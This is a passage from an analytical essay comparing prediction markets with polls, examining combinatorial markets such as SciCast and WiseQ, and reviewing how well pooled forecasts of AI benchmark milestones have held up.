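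The comparison among superforecasters probably overstates how well polls do against markets. Returning superforecasters could choose between the poll and the market, and 85 of the 107 who made a choice picked the poll. Most superforecasters in the market were newly promoted. Returning superforecasters had been more accurate than new ones in the previous season, so the poll may have had the stronger group.

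The market's prices were also too moderate. Extremizing them by a factor of 1.32, the best value for the previous season's market, improved the superforecasters' market score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the adjusted poll's 0.156. An organiser who adjusts only the poll may therefore be comparing a corrected forecast with an uncorrected one. However, Dana and colleagues had found no gain from extremizing order-book prices, so the correction a market needs seems to depend on its design.

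Choosing better forecasters improved the score by 0.045, three times the difference between the two systems. The unadjusted average of two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people) beat the fully adjusted poll of 430 ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters did better because they were better at telling apart events that would happen and events that wouldn't (discrimination), as the ordinary crowds were about as well calibrated.

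Both polls and markets can identify top forecasters. Superforecasters who had qualified by making money in a market later did as well in polls as those who had qualified through polls. Further down the rankings, markets were less reliable. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and their rank in the next was 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, perhaps because one large bet can determine a trader's results for the year.

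### Superforecasters against Polymarket

All the tournament markets used play money. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that nobody knew whether thousands of traders betting real money would do better. Polymarket now has such traders, and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, has compared its superforecasters with them.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Both groups gave probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. Weighting every meeting equally gave scores of 0.102 and 0.126, respectively.

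Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts. He included every meeting and every day for which both forecasts existed, which is reassuring. But the company chose central banks as the subject of the contest, and he says its forecasters already had a strong record there.

The 1,756 forecasts are much less evidence than they seem, because they cover only 25 meetings. The roughly 70 forecasts for each meeting share one outcome, so a crowd that leans the right way in the first week will usually still be ahead in the tenth. The 25 outcomes aren't fully independent either, because central banks respond to the same inflation and often move together.

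The superforecasters' lead of 0.024 per meeting adds up to 0.6 over 25 meetings, and a single meeting could account for all of it. This would happen if the two crowds tied on the other 24 and, throughout the run-up to the remaining one, the superforecasters gave the eventual decision 50% while Polymarket gave it 26%, with both ruling out the third option. Karvetski gives no margin of error, so the result is a reason to doubt the claim by Polymarket's chief executive that it is the most accurate forecaster available, but it doesn't establish that superforecasters are better.

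Research on the exchanges is growing, but much of it doesn't test prices against polls. One example is an April 2026 working paper by Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara on 41.6 million trades at Kalshi, described in an online list of research, *prediction markets* (2026). They found that "yes" contracts were systematically overpriced relative to how often they paid out. A planner might still keep this finding in mind when reading the price of an AI milestone, since "yes" usually means that the dramatic event happens.

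### Forecasters who can see the price

Another way to test a market price is to show it to forecasters and see whether they can improve on it. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting systems from the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with half its questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and INFER. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) analysed the results in August 2026. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions of this type, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate.

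For each question, Dominus subtracted the price's squared error from the entry's, then resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average difference could vary by chance. With 527 entries, some would look better than the market by chance, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The data and code are public.

The method is broadly sound, but the test was harder than the main result suggests. Dominus writes that the 442 did worse than the price they were given. However, participants saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, and their forecasts were compared with the price on the due date. On the 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 on the single scale and the newer one 0.0767, so anyone who copied the price they saw would have lost by about 0.008.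 Dominus also compares forecasts with the price participants saw. Even against that price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries, about three-quarters, did no better than copying it, although this count involves no significance test.

Nearly all the entries are AI systems, and many are weak. The institute's own baseline models were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the price. They improved a great deal when they were given it, but were still less accurate than the price itself. Their failure to beat the price is weak evidence about how a well-run poll of people would do. The "price" is also not always a market price, because Metaculus collects probabilities rather than trades.

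The human entry is more relevant here. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions and could see the market prices as they did so. On the 57 questions that have since resolved, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the due-date price scored 0.1003. The difference is significant when tested alone (p = 0.017), but not after correction for 527 tests.

That correction seems too strict for the superforecasters. They were the benchmark's human comparison group, and nobody picked them from the list of 527 because they had scored well. The case for relaxing the correction is weaker for the AI system Cassi, which had a slightly larger lead over the market price. Dominus argues that others had named Cassi in advance, but the institute had singled it out for its high score on this same benchmark.

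Even so, 57 questions answered on a single day are a small sample. Several may have depended on the same news, but the resampling treats them as independent. The superforecasters' result fits Dana and colleagues' finding that people who can see a price may still have something to add to it. It can't show whether the superforecasters or the market would be more accurate if the superforecasters couldn't see the price.

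### Questions that stay open for years

These results come from short-term forecasts about sport, geopolitics and interest rates. The football forecasts were hours old when the games ended. Half the questions across the tournament's four seasons closed within 82 days, and the central-bank forecasts covered about ten weeks per meeting. H, the eight-hour milestone, doesn't close until the end of 2027, and R, the automated researcher, closes a year later.

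Polls did best against market prices far from the deadline. In the study by Dana and colleagues, where lower scores are better, the adjusted beliefs scored 0.232 and prices 0.271 in the first half of a question's life. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. The researchers fitted a straight line to the daily differences. According to that line, in a market with almost no gap between the best buying and selling offers, prices overtake the adjusted beliefs about three months before the question closes.

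Extending that line to AI milestones would be a mistake. At two years, the line would give the poll a lead of 0.29, more than the market's entire average error of 0.227. The trial can't show whether the poll would lead on a question like R, or by how much.

Long-dated markets can overprice unlikely events because traders' money is tied up until the contract closes. Suppose R has a 5% chance and closes in two years, and traders could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract has a 95% chance of paying a dollar, but a trader who has to wait two years for it should pay only 0.95/1.04², or about 88 cents. The "yes" contract could then stay at 12 cents, more than double the right probability, and no one would have a reason to correct it. An exchange could reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds.

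However, tied-up money doesn't explain most of what Dana and colleagues saw. The beliefs' early lead came mainly from being better than prices at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Tied-up money should have left early prices good at this but poorly calibrated. The researchers also checked whether traders with useful opinions had failed to find a trading partner, but adding the beliefs attached to unfilled orders made no difference.

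Polls also have trouble with questions that take years to resolve. Much of the adjusted polls' success came from weighting forecasters by track record, and in the fourth season the most accurate ordinary forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one. Atanasov estimates that it takes around twenty resolved questions to learn which forecasters should get more weight. A tournament that closes over a hundred questions a year reaches that number quickly. A panel that forecasts only milestones several years away would have to base its weights on accuracy in other subjects, and none of these trials tested whether people who are good at forecasting elections are also good at forecasting AI.

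## Whether linking questions makes forecasts more accurate

The trials on football, geopolitics and interest rates kept every question separate, so they don't test whether linking questions helps. Comparing a combinatorial market with a plain poll doesn't isolate the effect of links either. The market may do better because of trading itself, since even unlinked markets beat the simple average in the tournament. Its traders may also have known more than the people in the poll or had stronger incentives to try hard. Only the lead that remains after accounting for trading and these differences between participants can be attributed to links.

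A clean test would give similar people the same pay and the same kind of market, but link the questions for only half of them. Laboratory experiments come close to this, but most field studies don't. In one field study, the team partly approximated such a test by replaying its market's trades with the links removed.

### How big the gain could be

The invented probabilities for H and R give a rough idea of what to look for. Suppose H, the eight-hour milestone, settles at the end of 2027. The forecast for R, the automated researcher, should then move from 0.26 to 0.5 if H happened and to 0.1 if it didn't. A poll that stays at 0.26 has an expected Brier score that is too high by

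0.4 × (0.5 − 0.26)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.26)² = 0.038.

A link would remove that error immediately, but the people forecasting R also read the news. If they take two weeks to catch up, the link saves 0.038 on only 14 of the 366 days that R stays open, an average of about 0.0015 per day. If they take three months, the average is nearly 0.01. Links should therefore help most on questions that few people revisit, and hardly at all on questions that many people already follow.

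Wrong links make forecasts worse in the same way. If the true chance of R is 30% once H has happened, a market that automatically moves the forecast for R to 50% adds 0.04 to the expected score until someone corrects it, compared with only 0.0016 if the forecast had stayed at 26%.

### Experiments with planted information

In a laboratory, researchers can give each participant part of the relevant information, work out what all of it implies together, and measure how close each method comes to that answer. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida did this in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), using events that were "sparsely correlated", meaning that most pairs had little or no connection. One version had three people and three yes-or-no variables. The other had six people and eight variables, which makes 256 joint outcomes. It takes 255 numbers to fully describe the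 probabilities of those outcomes, but separate markets on the eight variables produce only eight prices.

The experiment compared separate markets with two combinatorial ones. The first was a call market, which collects orders and executes them together, and the second used Hanson's market maker. Other participants worked alone and reported their probabilities under a scoring rule, and the researchers pooled those reports in two ways. These participants could describe links between questions without trading, so comparing their pooled reports with the combinatorial markets helps to separate the effect of trading from the effect of links.

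All three researchers also worked on the Policy Analysis Market, a planned combinatorial market on Middle Eastern politics and economies that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. *The Policy Analysis Market* (Polk, Hanson and colleagues, 2003) describes tests with groups of Caltech students in which both combinatorial designs outperformed a market that allowed bets only on single events.

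The market maker could have won only because it always offers a price, but the call market won too, and it has to match people's orders with one another. The ability to bet on combinations therefore probably contributed.

Polk and colleagues don't report how large the lead was, and some of them worked for the company building the market. They also modelled the experiment on the conditions they expected in that market, with each trader knowing a little about a few issues, often in the form "if B happens, A is likely". Those conditions favour a market with conditional bets. No experiment with planted information can settle whether people who follow AI have much knowledge of this kind and would report it.

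Separate markets may also have been a weak baseline. *Prediction Markets: Alternative Mechanisms for Complex Environments with Few Traders* describes another set of laboratory experiments, in which an iterated poll beat an ordinary order-book market when information was complex. In this kind of poll, also called the Delphi method, people state their forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. An organiser with six experts and eight related questions could try several rounds of polling before building a combinatorial market.

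### DAGGRE and SciCast

George Mason University made the largest attempts to run combinatorial markets on real events, funded by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that also funded the forecasting tournament. The first was DAGGRE, which entered that tournament with questions on foreign affairs. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues describe a market that ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. They list user payments of $3,000 a month, presumably in total, and no reward for accuracy. Powell, Hanson and colleagues (2013) report the team's experiments on combinatorial markets in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*.

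DAGGRE's traders could make conditional bets only within groups of directly connected questions, and the largest group had about six questions. DAGGRE therefore tested only the links its network happened to contain.

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament while relying mostly on polls and markets that kept questions separate. That suggests an organiser can do very well without links, but it isn't evidence that links are useless, because the project had thousands of forecasters, put many of them in teams, and could pick out the best. DAGGRE might have lost by a wider margin without its links.

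SciCast followed in January 2014 and covered science and technology. Before the launch, Hanson and colleagues planned for about 1,000 questions and 3,000 users a month. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that it had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day.

Those are respectable numbers for a research project, but at 200 forecasts a day, each of the 800 questions received only one new forecast every four days on average. The questions form 319,600 pairs, so covering every pair once would have taken more than four years, even if each forecast had been a conditional bet on a different pair. Nobody would want full coverage, because most pairs are unrelated, but a market this size still depends on traders finding the few hundred links that matter and on somebody returning to correct them when circumstances change.

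Low activity also makes accuracy harder to measure. Laskey and colleagues note that one point on SciCast's calibration chart came from a single forecast, when somebody briefly moved a price to the top of the range and then back. If a chart counts each price change equally, a mistake lasting five minutes has as much influence as a price that stood for a month.

SciCast's incentives also changed. Most users played for points, and badges and thank-you notes had little effect on their activity. Small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in it. From November 2014 to March 2015, the project offered rewards for accuracy, with $2,250 to spend at Amazon for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135. Any comparison of SciCast's accuracy before and after November would therefore also include the effect of these prizes.

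Prizes for rank can also undo the incentive to forecast honestly that the logarithmic rule creates. A forecaster in 200th place wins nothing by finishing 160th, so she may prefer a risky forecast that will probably ruin her score but could put her among the winners.

For these reasons, the percentage by which DAGGRE or SciCast beat a simple average does not measure the value of links. Averaging forecasts made by the same traders would remove the difference in participants, but it would not separate the effect of links from that of trading. The market would also gain an advantage from ignoring stale answers, which a poll can do without a market. The missing comparison is between two versions of the same market, one that passes each trade on to related questions and one that doesn't.

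Much of the technical work addressed how to run a combinatorial market rather than whether linking questions makes forecasts more accurate. *Combinatorial prediction markets for fusing information from distributed experts and models* (Laskey, Hanson and Twardy, 2015) presents algorithms for the market's basic computations, and Laskey and colleagues later compared three ways of tracking traders' assets. This work is useful to anyone who wants to run such a market, but a market that computes its prices correctly can still make inaccurate forecasts.

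SciCast's subject was close to AI milestones. One question, whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017, had the same form as H: a technical achievement with a deadline. But SciCast lost its main funding in 2015 and stopped running more than two years before that deadline. An organiser testing whether links help with R faces the same risk, because the market has to stay open until the end of 2028.

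### The 2012 election market

Elections avoid that problem, since hundreds of related questions close on one night. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes WiseQ, a market that a Microsoft Research team ran for the 2012 US elections, in which people could bet on millions of combinations of outcomes. It ran from 16 September to election day, 6 November, and each user received 1,400 points of play money. A menu offered 23 kinds of prediction, such as one party winning both Ohio and Virginia.

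Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 made a total of 3,137 trades. More than a third of these traders made at least one combined prediction, mostly on the presidential race in several states. The average numbers of trades per user imply that about 490 trades, or roughly one in six, were combined. These trades were also small, with the 12 most popular combinations attracting about 14,000 points in total, compared with about 166,000 for the 12 most popular single questions.

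Ordinary users will make combined bets if the website makes it easy, but they put most of their money on the obvious questions. About half of the 514 different contracts people bought had only one trader each. Those contracts would have been hard to sell on an exchange that had to match buyers with sellers, which supports Hanson's case for a market maker.

Play money could have encouraged wild bets, since users lost no real money by finishing last. Dudík and colleagues looked for this in the users' returns. Many users lost everything they had spent, but no comparable group won enormous amounts, and the median return was a gain of 12%. The users with the best returns also put a larger share of their money into combined bets than other users did. Dudík and colleagues take this as evidence that such bets improved the market's accuracy. It could equally mean that people who knew more about politics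 enjoyed making complicated predictions.

### Comparing WiseQ with other forecasts

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ's prices with two benchmarks that David Rothschild, a member of the team, had helped develop. One was a statistical model based on factors such as the economy and past results. Its forecasts dated from February for the presidential races and June for the Senate races, so it was easy to beat by autumn. The other, PredictWise, was harder to beat. It combined the statistical model with polls and prices from the betting exchanges Betfair and Intrade, and it updated in real time.

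Every four hours, the researchers computed the average logarithmic score across 51 presidential contests (the states and Washington, DC) and 33 Senate races. WiseQ beat both benchmarks on the presidential contests for most of the period, but was slightly less accurate on the Senate races.

The presidential result owes a lot to the organisers, who set the opening prices. They reported that these prices were already very accurate, which left traders little to improve. Traders added much more on Senate, House and governors' races, but the opening prices there were poorer, so WiseQ started further behind PredictWise. Neither comparison isolates the effect of linking questions, because WiseQ and PredictWise differed in almost everything.

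The researchers also compared forecasts for pairs of states. There are 1,275 pairs, and each has four possible outcomes. PredictWise gave a probability only for each state, so Dudík and colleagues built its pair forecasts using two simple rules. The independence rule multiplies the two probabilities. The ranking rule assumes that a candidate who wins a less favourable state also wins every more favourable one. If Obama has a 55% chance in one state and 40% in another, the rules give these results:

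| Outcome | Independence rule | Ranking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obama wins both | 22% | 40% |
| Obama wins only the first | 33% | 15% |
| Obama wins only the second | 18% | 0% |
| Romney wins both | 27% | 45% |

WiseQ had a bigger lead on pairs than on individual races, but part of this lead also came from the opening prices. For each contract on two states, the organisers set the opening chance of a Republican win in both with a formula that mixed independence with the strongest possible correlation. For two states at 50% each, independence gives 25%, the strongest correlation gives 50%, and an even mixture gives 37.5%. WiseQ's prices therefore included a sensible correlation before anyone traded, while calculating pair forecasts for its opponent meant assuming either no correlation or too much.

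The two PredictWise rules test the effect of linking more cleanly than WiseQ does. Both start from the same forecast for each state, and neither involves extra trading or better-informed people, so the only difference between them is the assumed link. The ranking rule was consistently more accurate, so even a crude link improved forecasts of what two states would do together.

This improvement applies only to combinations. Both rules give the same forecasts for each state on its own, and therefore the same scores. In the H and R example, someone who gives the right probability to each event but treats them as independent does 0.101 worse than necessary on the expected logarithmic score for the four joint outcomes, which equals the earlier measure of how much H reveals about R. A planner who needs to know whether both milestones will happen has good reason to want the link, even if it never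 improves either forecast separately.

WiseQ's prices also covered questions that state-by-state forecasts could not, such as how likely a candidate was to become president if he won Ohio. On the morning after the first presidential debate, they gave Romney a 17% chance of becoming president, rising to only 41% if he won Ohio. Obama's chance was better than 90% if he won Ohio. Romney lost Ohio, so the 41% forecast can't be scored, and the election tested Obama's conditional forecast only once.

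### Replaying the trades without links

Dudík and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of linking questions. They replayed the same orders from their traders in two simulated markets. One adjusted the prices of related contracts after each trade, as WiseQ had done, and the other priced each question separately.

WiseQ had recorded what people bought and what they paid, but not the most they would have paid, so the researchers drew that maximum at random for the replay. Someone who had paid 60 cents, for example, got a limit between 60 cents and a dollar. They repeated the replay five times with different draws. They also tried many values of b, which controls how far each trade moves a price, and compared the best linked market with the best separate one.

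| Contracts scored | Logarithmic score | Quadratic (Brier-type) score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that users bought | Links better | No improvement |
| Presidential races | Links better | Separate slightly better |
| Senate, House and governors' races | Links better | Links better |

The benefit was clearest on the less popular races, as you'd expect if links mainly help where few people are trading. Within that group, it was clear on contracts about how many races a party would win. The expected number of Senate seats equals the sum of the chances of winning each one, so news about one state should move the total. In a separate market on the total, the price doesn't reflect that news until a trader works out the new sum.

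AI milestones offer similar cases. If three companies have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of passing the eight-hour threshold by a given date, the expected number that pass is 0.9, however strongly their results depend on one another. When one of the three probabilities rises, a computer can update the total without anyone judging a conditional probability. The link between H and R does require someone to judge one, and the replay is weaker evidence for links of that kind.

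The conflicting results on the two scores are harder to interpret. Dudík and colleagues say the conflict isn't very surprising, because their market maker is designed to do well on the logarithmic score. The same changes can improve one score and worsen the other. Suppose links raise a neglected forecast from 1% to 10% and lower 15 good forecasts from 90% to 85%, and all 16 events happen. The total logarithmic score improves by 1.45, because of the one forecast that was nearly certain and wrong, but the total Brier score gets worse by 0.017. A planner who would suffer badly from dismissing a milestone as impossible should care more about the logarithmic score, while someone who makes many small decisions might prefer the Brier score.

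The replay probably overstates the benefit of linking questions. In a real market without links, traders would have seen prices that lagged behind the news and could have profited by correcting them. The simulation only repeats orders that people placed while WiseQ was correcting related prices for them. But it also leaves out any extra bets people might have made in a better linked market, which could understate the benefit. The researchers also chose the best value of b after seeing the results, which helped both the linked and unlinked markets, but not necessarily equally.

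The setting for how hard prices are to move made a large difference. The best value was about 3,000 for presidential contracts and about 20 for the Senate, House and governors' races, where few people traded and each trade needed to move the price further. WiseQ used the same value for all contracts, at first 1,000 and later 500 and 350. With better settings, it would have come much closer to PredictWise's accuracy on the Senate. An organiser who links questions but makes prices too hard to move on those with little trading could lose much of the benefit.

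All of this evidence comes from one election. Results in different states tend to move together, so the thousands of outcomes amount to far fewer independent tests. The election also had a national swing, which favors links that assume one. Those links might have done worse if states had moved in different directions.

### Consistent answers in polls

Polls can benefit from related questions without using any link between events. Coherence weighting, for example, gives more influence to people whose own answers are consistent with each other. Asking someone for the probability of H and later of "not H" shows how careful they are, but not what H implies for R. If weighting by those answers improves the forecast, the gain comes from giving better participants more influence.

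Coherence adjustment has a similar complication. Turning answers of 0.7 for H and 0.5 for "not H" into 0.6 for H, as in the earlier example, averages two forecasts of H. The organiser might have achieved the same by asking about H twice and averaging the answers. Suppose a person's two answers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging them lowers that person's expected Brier score by 0.005. If errors are also independent between people, averaging across a poll of 50 already removes most of this error, so the gain shrinks to 0.0001.

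The study of about 16,000 people who forecast the 2008 US election, mentioned earlier, used weighting and adjustment together, so its gain can't be credited to links alone. To isolate the effect of links, an organiser could collect the same number of answers from everyone, but ask half the group about related events and the other half the same question in different words. If both groups improved equally, the gain would come from the extra answers, which reduce noise and reveal careless participants, and not from the links.

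Adjustment does use a link when many people have forecast "H and R" but hardly anyone has forecast R. R must be at least as likely as "H and R", so the forecasts of "H and R" set a minimum for the probability of R.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

AI forecasting systems make larger trials practical because they can answer hundreds of extra questions without fatigue. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested whether breaking a question into parts improves forecasts. They had an AI system write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and sampled 500 at random. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions whose answers should help forecast the main one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, researched and forecast the sub-questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read all of this, along with the original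 research, and gave a final probability.

The Brier score on the single scale fell from 0.141 without sub-questions to 0.132 with them. The improvement is borderline, although the researchers call it significant. When they resampled the questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the 95% needed to pass even a one-sided 5% test.

With the sub-questions, the final forecaster also saw several more rounds of research, which the agent carried out two days after the original research and which could include newer information. We therefore can't tell whether splitting the question helped or just the additional research. A fairer comparison would have given the baseline the same amount of additional research on the same day, without splitting the question.

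The Brier score improved entirely because the probabilities were better calibrated. With sub-questions, miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. The forecasts were therefore no better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and may have been slightly worse. Both figures are rough, because they come from 500 questions divided into ten groups, but they are the opposite of what you'd expect if the sub-questions had supplied important new information.

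Subtracting the same amount from every forecast is much simpler and might have produced most of the gain. All the models that Bosse and colleagues tested overestimated the chance of "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42% on the full set, when only 29% of the questions resolved "yes". Subtracting a model's average overestimate from each of its forecasts lowers its Brier score by the square of that overestimate. Even for the least biased model, the reduction would be about 0.08², or 0.006, which is two-thirds of the improvement from sub-questions. An organiser could have estimated the size of the correction in advance, because about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes".

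The experiment also didn't link questions the way the H and R example does. The final model received the sub-forecasts as text and could use them in any way. It never had to give the probability of the main event if the answer to a sub-question was yes, and no program checked that its answers were consistent with each other. Bosse and colleagues call conditional questions a promising next step.

Their questions all closed by the end of December 2025, about ten weeks after the research, and none of the 12 topic groups they identified was about AI. When a question closes within ten weeks, a forecaster can often look up the current state of each sub-question. For R, the sub-questions might be whether H happens, whether AI agents can choose useful experiments, and whether a laboratory would announce the result. Some of these might not be resolved for years, so the system would be combining several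 uncertain forecasts. If it was too optimistic about AI in general, it would probably be too optimistic about all of them.

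## How pooled forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have predicted how well AI systems would do by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. In most of the largest errors, AI systems did better than the crowd expected. But some forecasts were accurate or too high, and on at least one question, one crowd's forecast was far off while another's was close.

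### The first contest on AI test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest in August 2021 on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. They forecast the best score by any AI system on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

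Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of the pooled distribution. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it.

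On the day the MATH question closed, the developers of a model called Minerva published a result that raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When scores can jump like this, the size of a miss depends partly on where the deadline falls. The forecasters' main mistake was giving such a jump almost no chance.

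Hypermind's software may have made this worse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, said he would probably have put more weight on high scores without the limit, but he thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Their tool had no such limit, but they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would pass 50.3% even by then.

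Forecasts for the second year were better, though not on Hypermind. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared predictions from the summer of 2022 with the scores of June 2023. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and the MMLU record was at his 66th. Metaculus's crowd had given similar forecasts. Hypermind's crowd had an extra month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside its forecast distribution. Its median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

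Steinhardt ranked himself level with Metaculus and ahead of everyone else, but he was judging his own forecasts on just two questions. The comparison is more useful for showing that Hypermind's miss on MMLU was avoidable, because another crowd avoided it with less information.

One participant said they had not forecast on the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result months before the public. A pooled forecast can lack information that one member of the crowd has, and neither averaging nor trading will add it if that person has promised to keep it secret.

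### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts in several fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, including one about QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

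| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because general improvements in language models raise scores on all of these tests at once. The results still agree with those of the Hypermind contest, which used different people and a different way of collecting forecasts.

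The superforecasters erred partly because they missed recent news. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% around the time they answered. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in the later round.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, so the AI results alone are not enough reason for organisers to ask AI experts instead. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

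The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, by about one standard deviation. It also did slightly better than assuming nothing would change, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat extending the current trend.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 about dates or quantities, and compared two ways of pooling the same forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also weights forecasters by past performance and extremizes the result. The review scored forecasts of dates and quantities with the continuous ranked probability score. Lower scores are better in both columns.

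| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Metaculus published the review partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". That claim relied on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions. On the full set, the community did clearly better than always forecasting 50%, but that is easy to beat. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". If the AI questions resolved "yes" at the same rate, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community. The Metaculus Prediction would still have scored much better.

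The baseline for dates and quantities is also easy to beat. It spreads probability evenly over the range the question writer chose, so it does badly whenever that range was wide and the answer was predictable.

Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would score on the 64 questions. Such a community would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score gives no reason to think the real community was miscalibrated. But 64 questions are too few to show that it was calibrated. Many of them concerned laws, funding or companies rather than what AI systems can do.

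*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an outside review, found that forecasters on one group of questions had been too confident and had been surprised in both directions. The main fault of Metaculus forecasts may therefore have been overconfidence rather than consistently underestimating AI.

### The expert panel's short-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public is part of LEAP, a monthly series described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Few of its questions have resolved so far.

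One forecast that has mostly been settled concerns LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of tough programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

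The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks rests on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and when several models are tested on several sets of problems, the best result will include some luck. The forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the best score and forecasters could have allowed for that luck. But the result is much weaker evidence that they misjudged the underlying pace of progress.

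LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more informative. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, up from a previous record of 20. When LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

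The expert forecast was then only 18 minutes above the record, with more than seven months to go. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. If the record doubled every four months, it would instead reach about 6.4 hours. The median expert seems to have expected much slower progress than the recent pace.

The same survey asked about the threshold in event H, 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. A record of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, doubling every seven months, would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert's two answers are therefore consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. It could slow, and the medians for the two questions may come from different people. But an organiser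 who had linked the questions could have asked the experts why they expected a slowdown.

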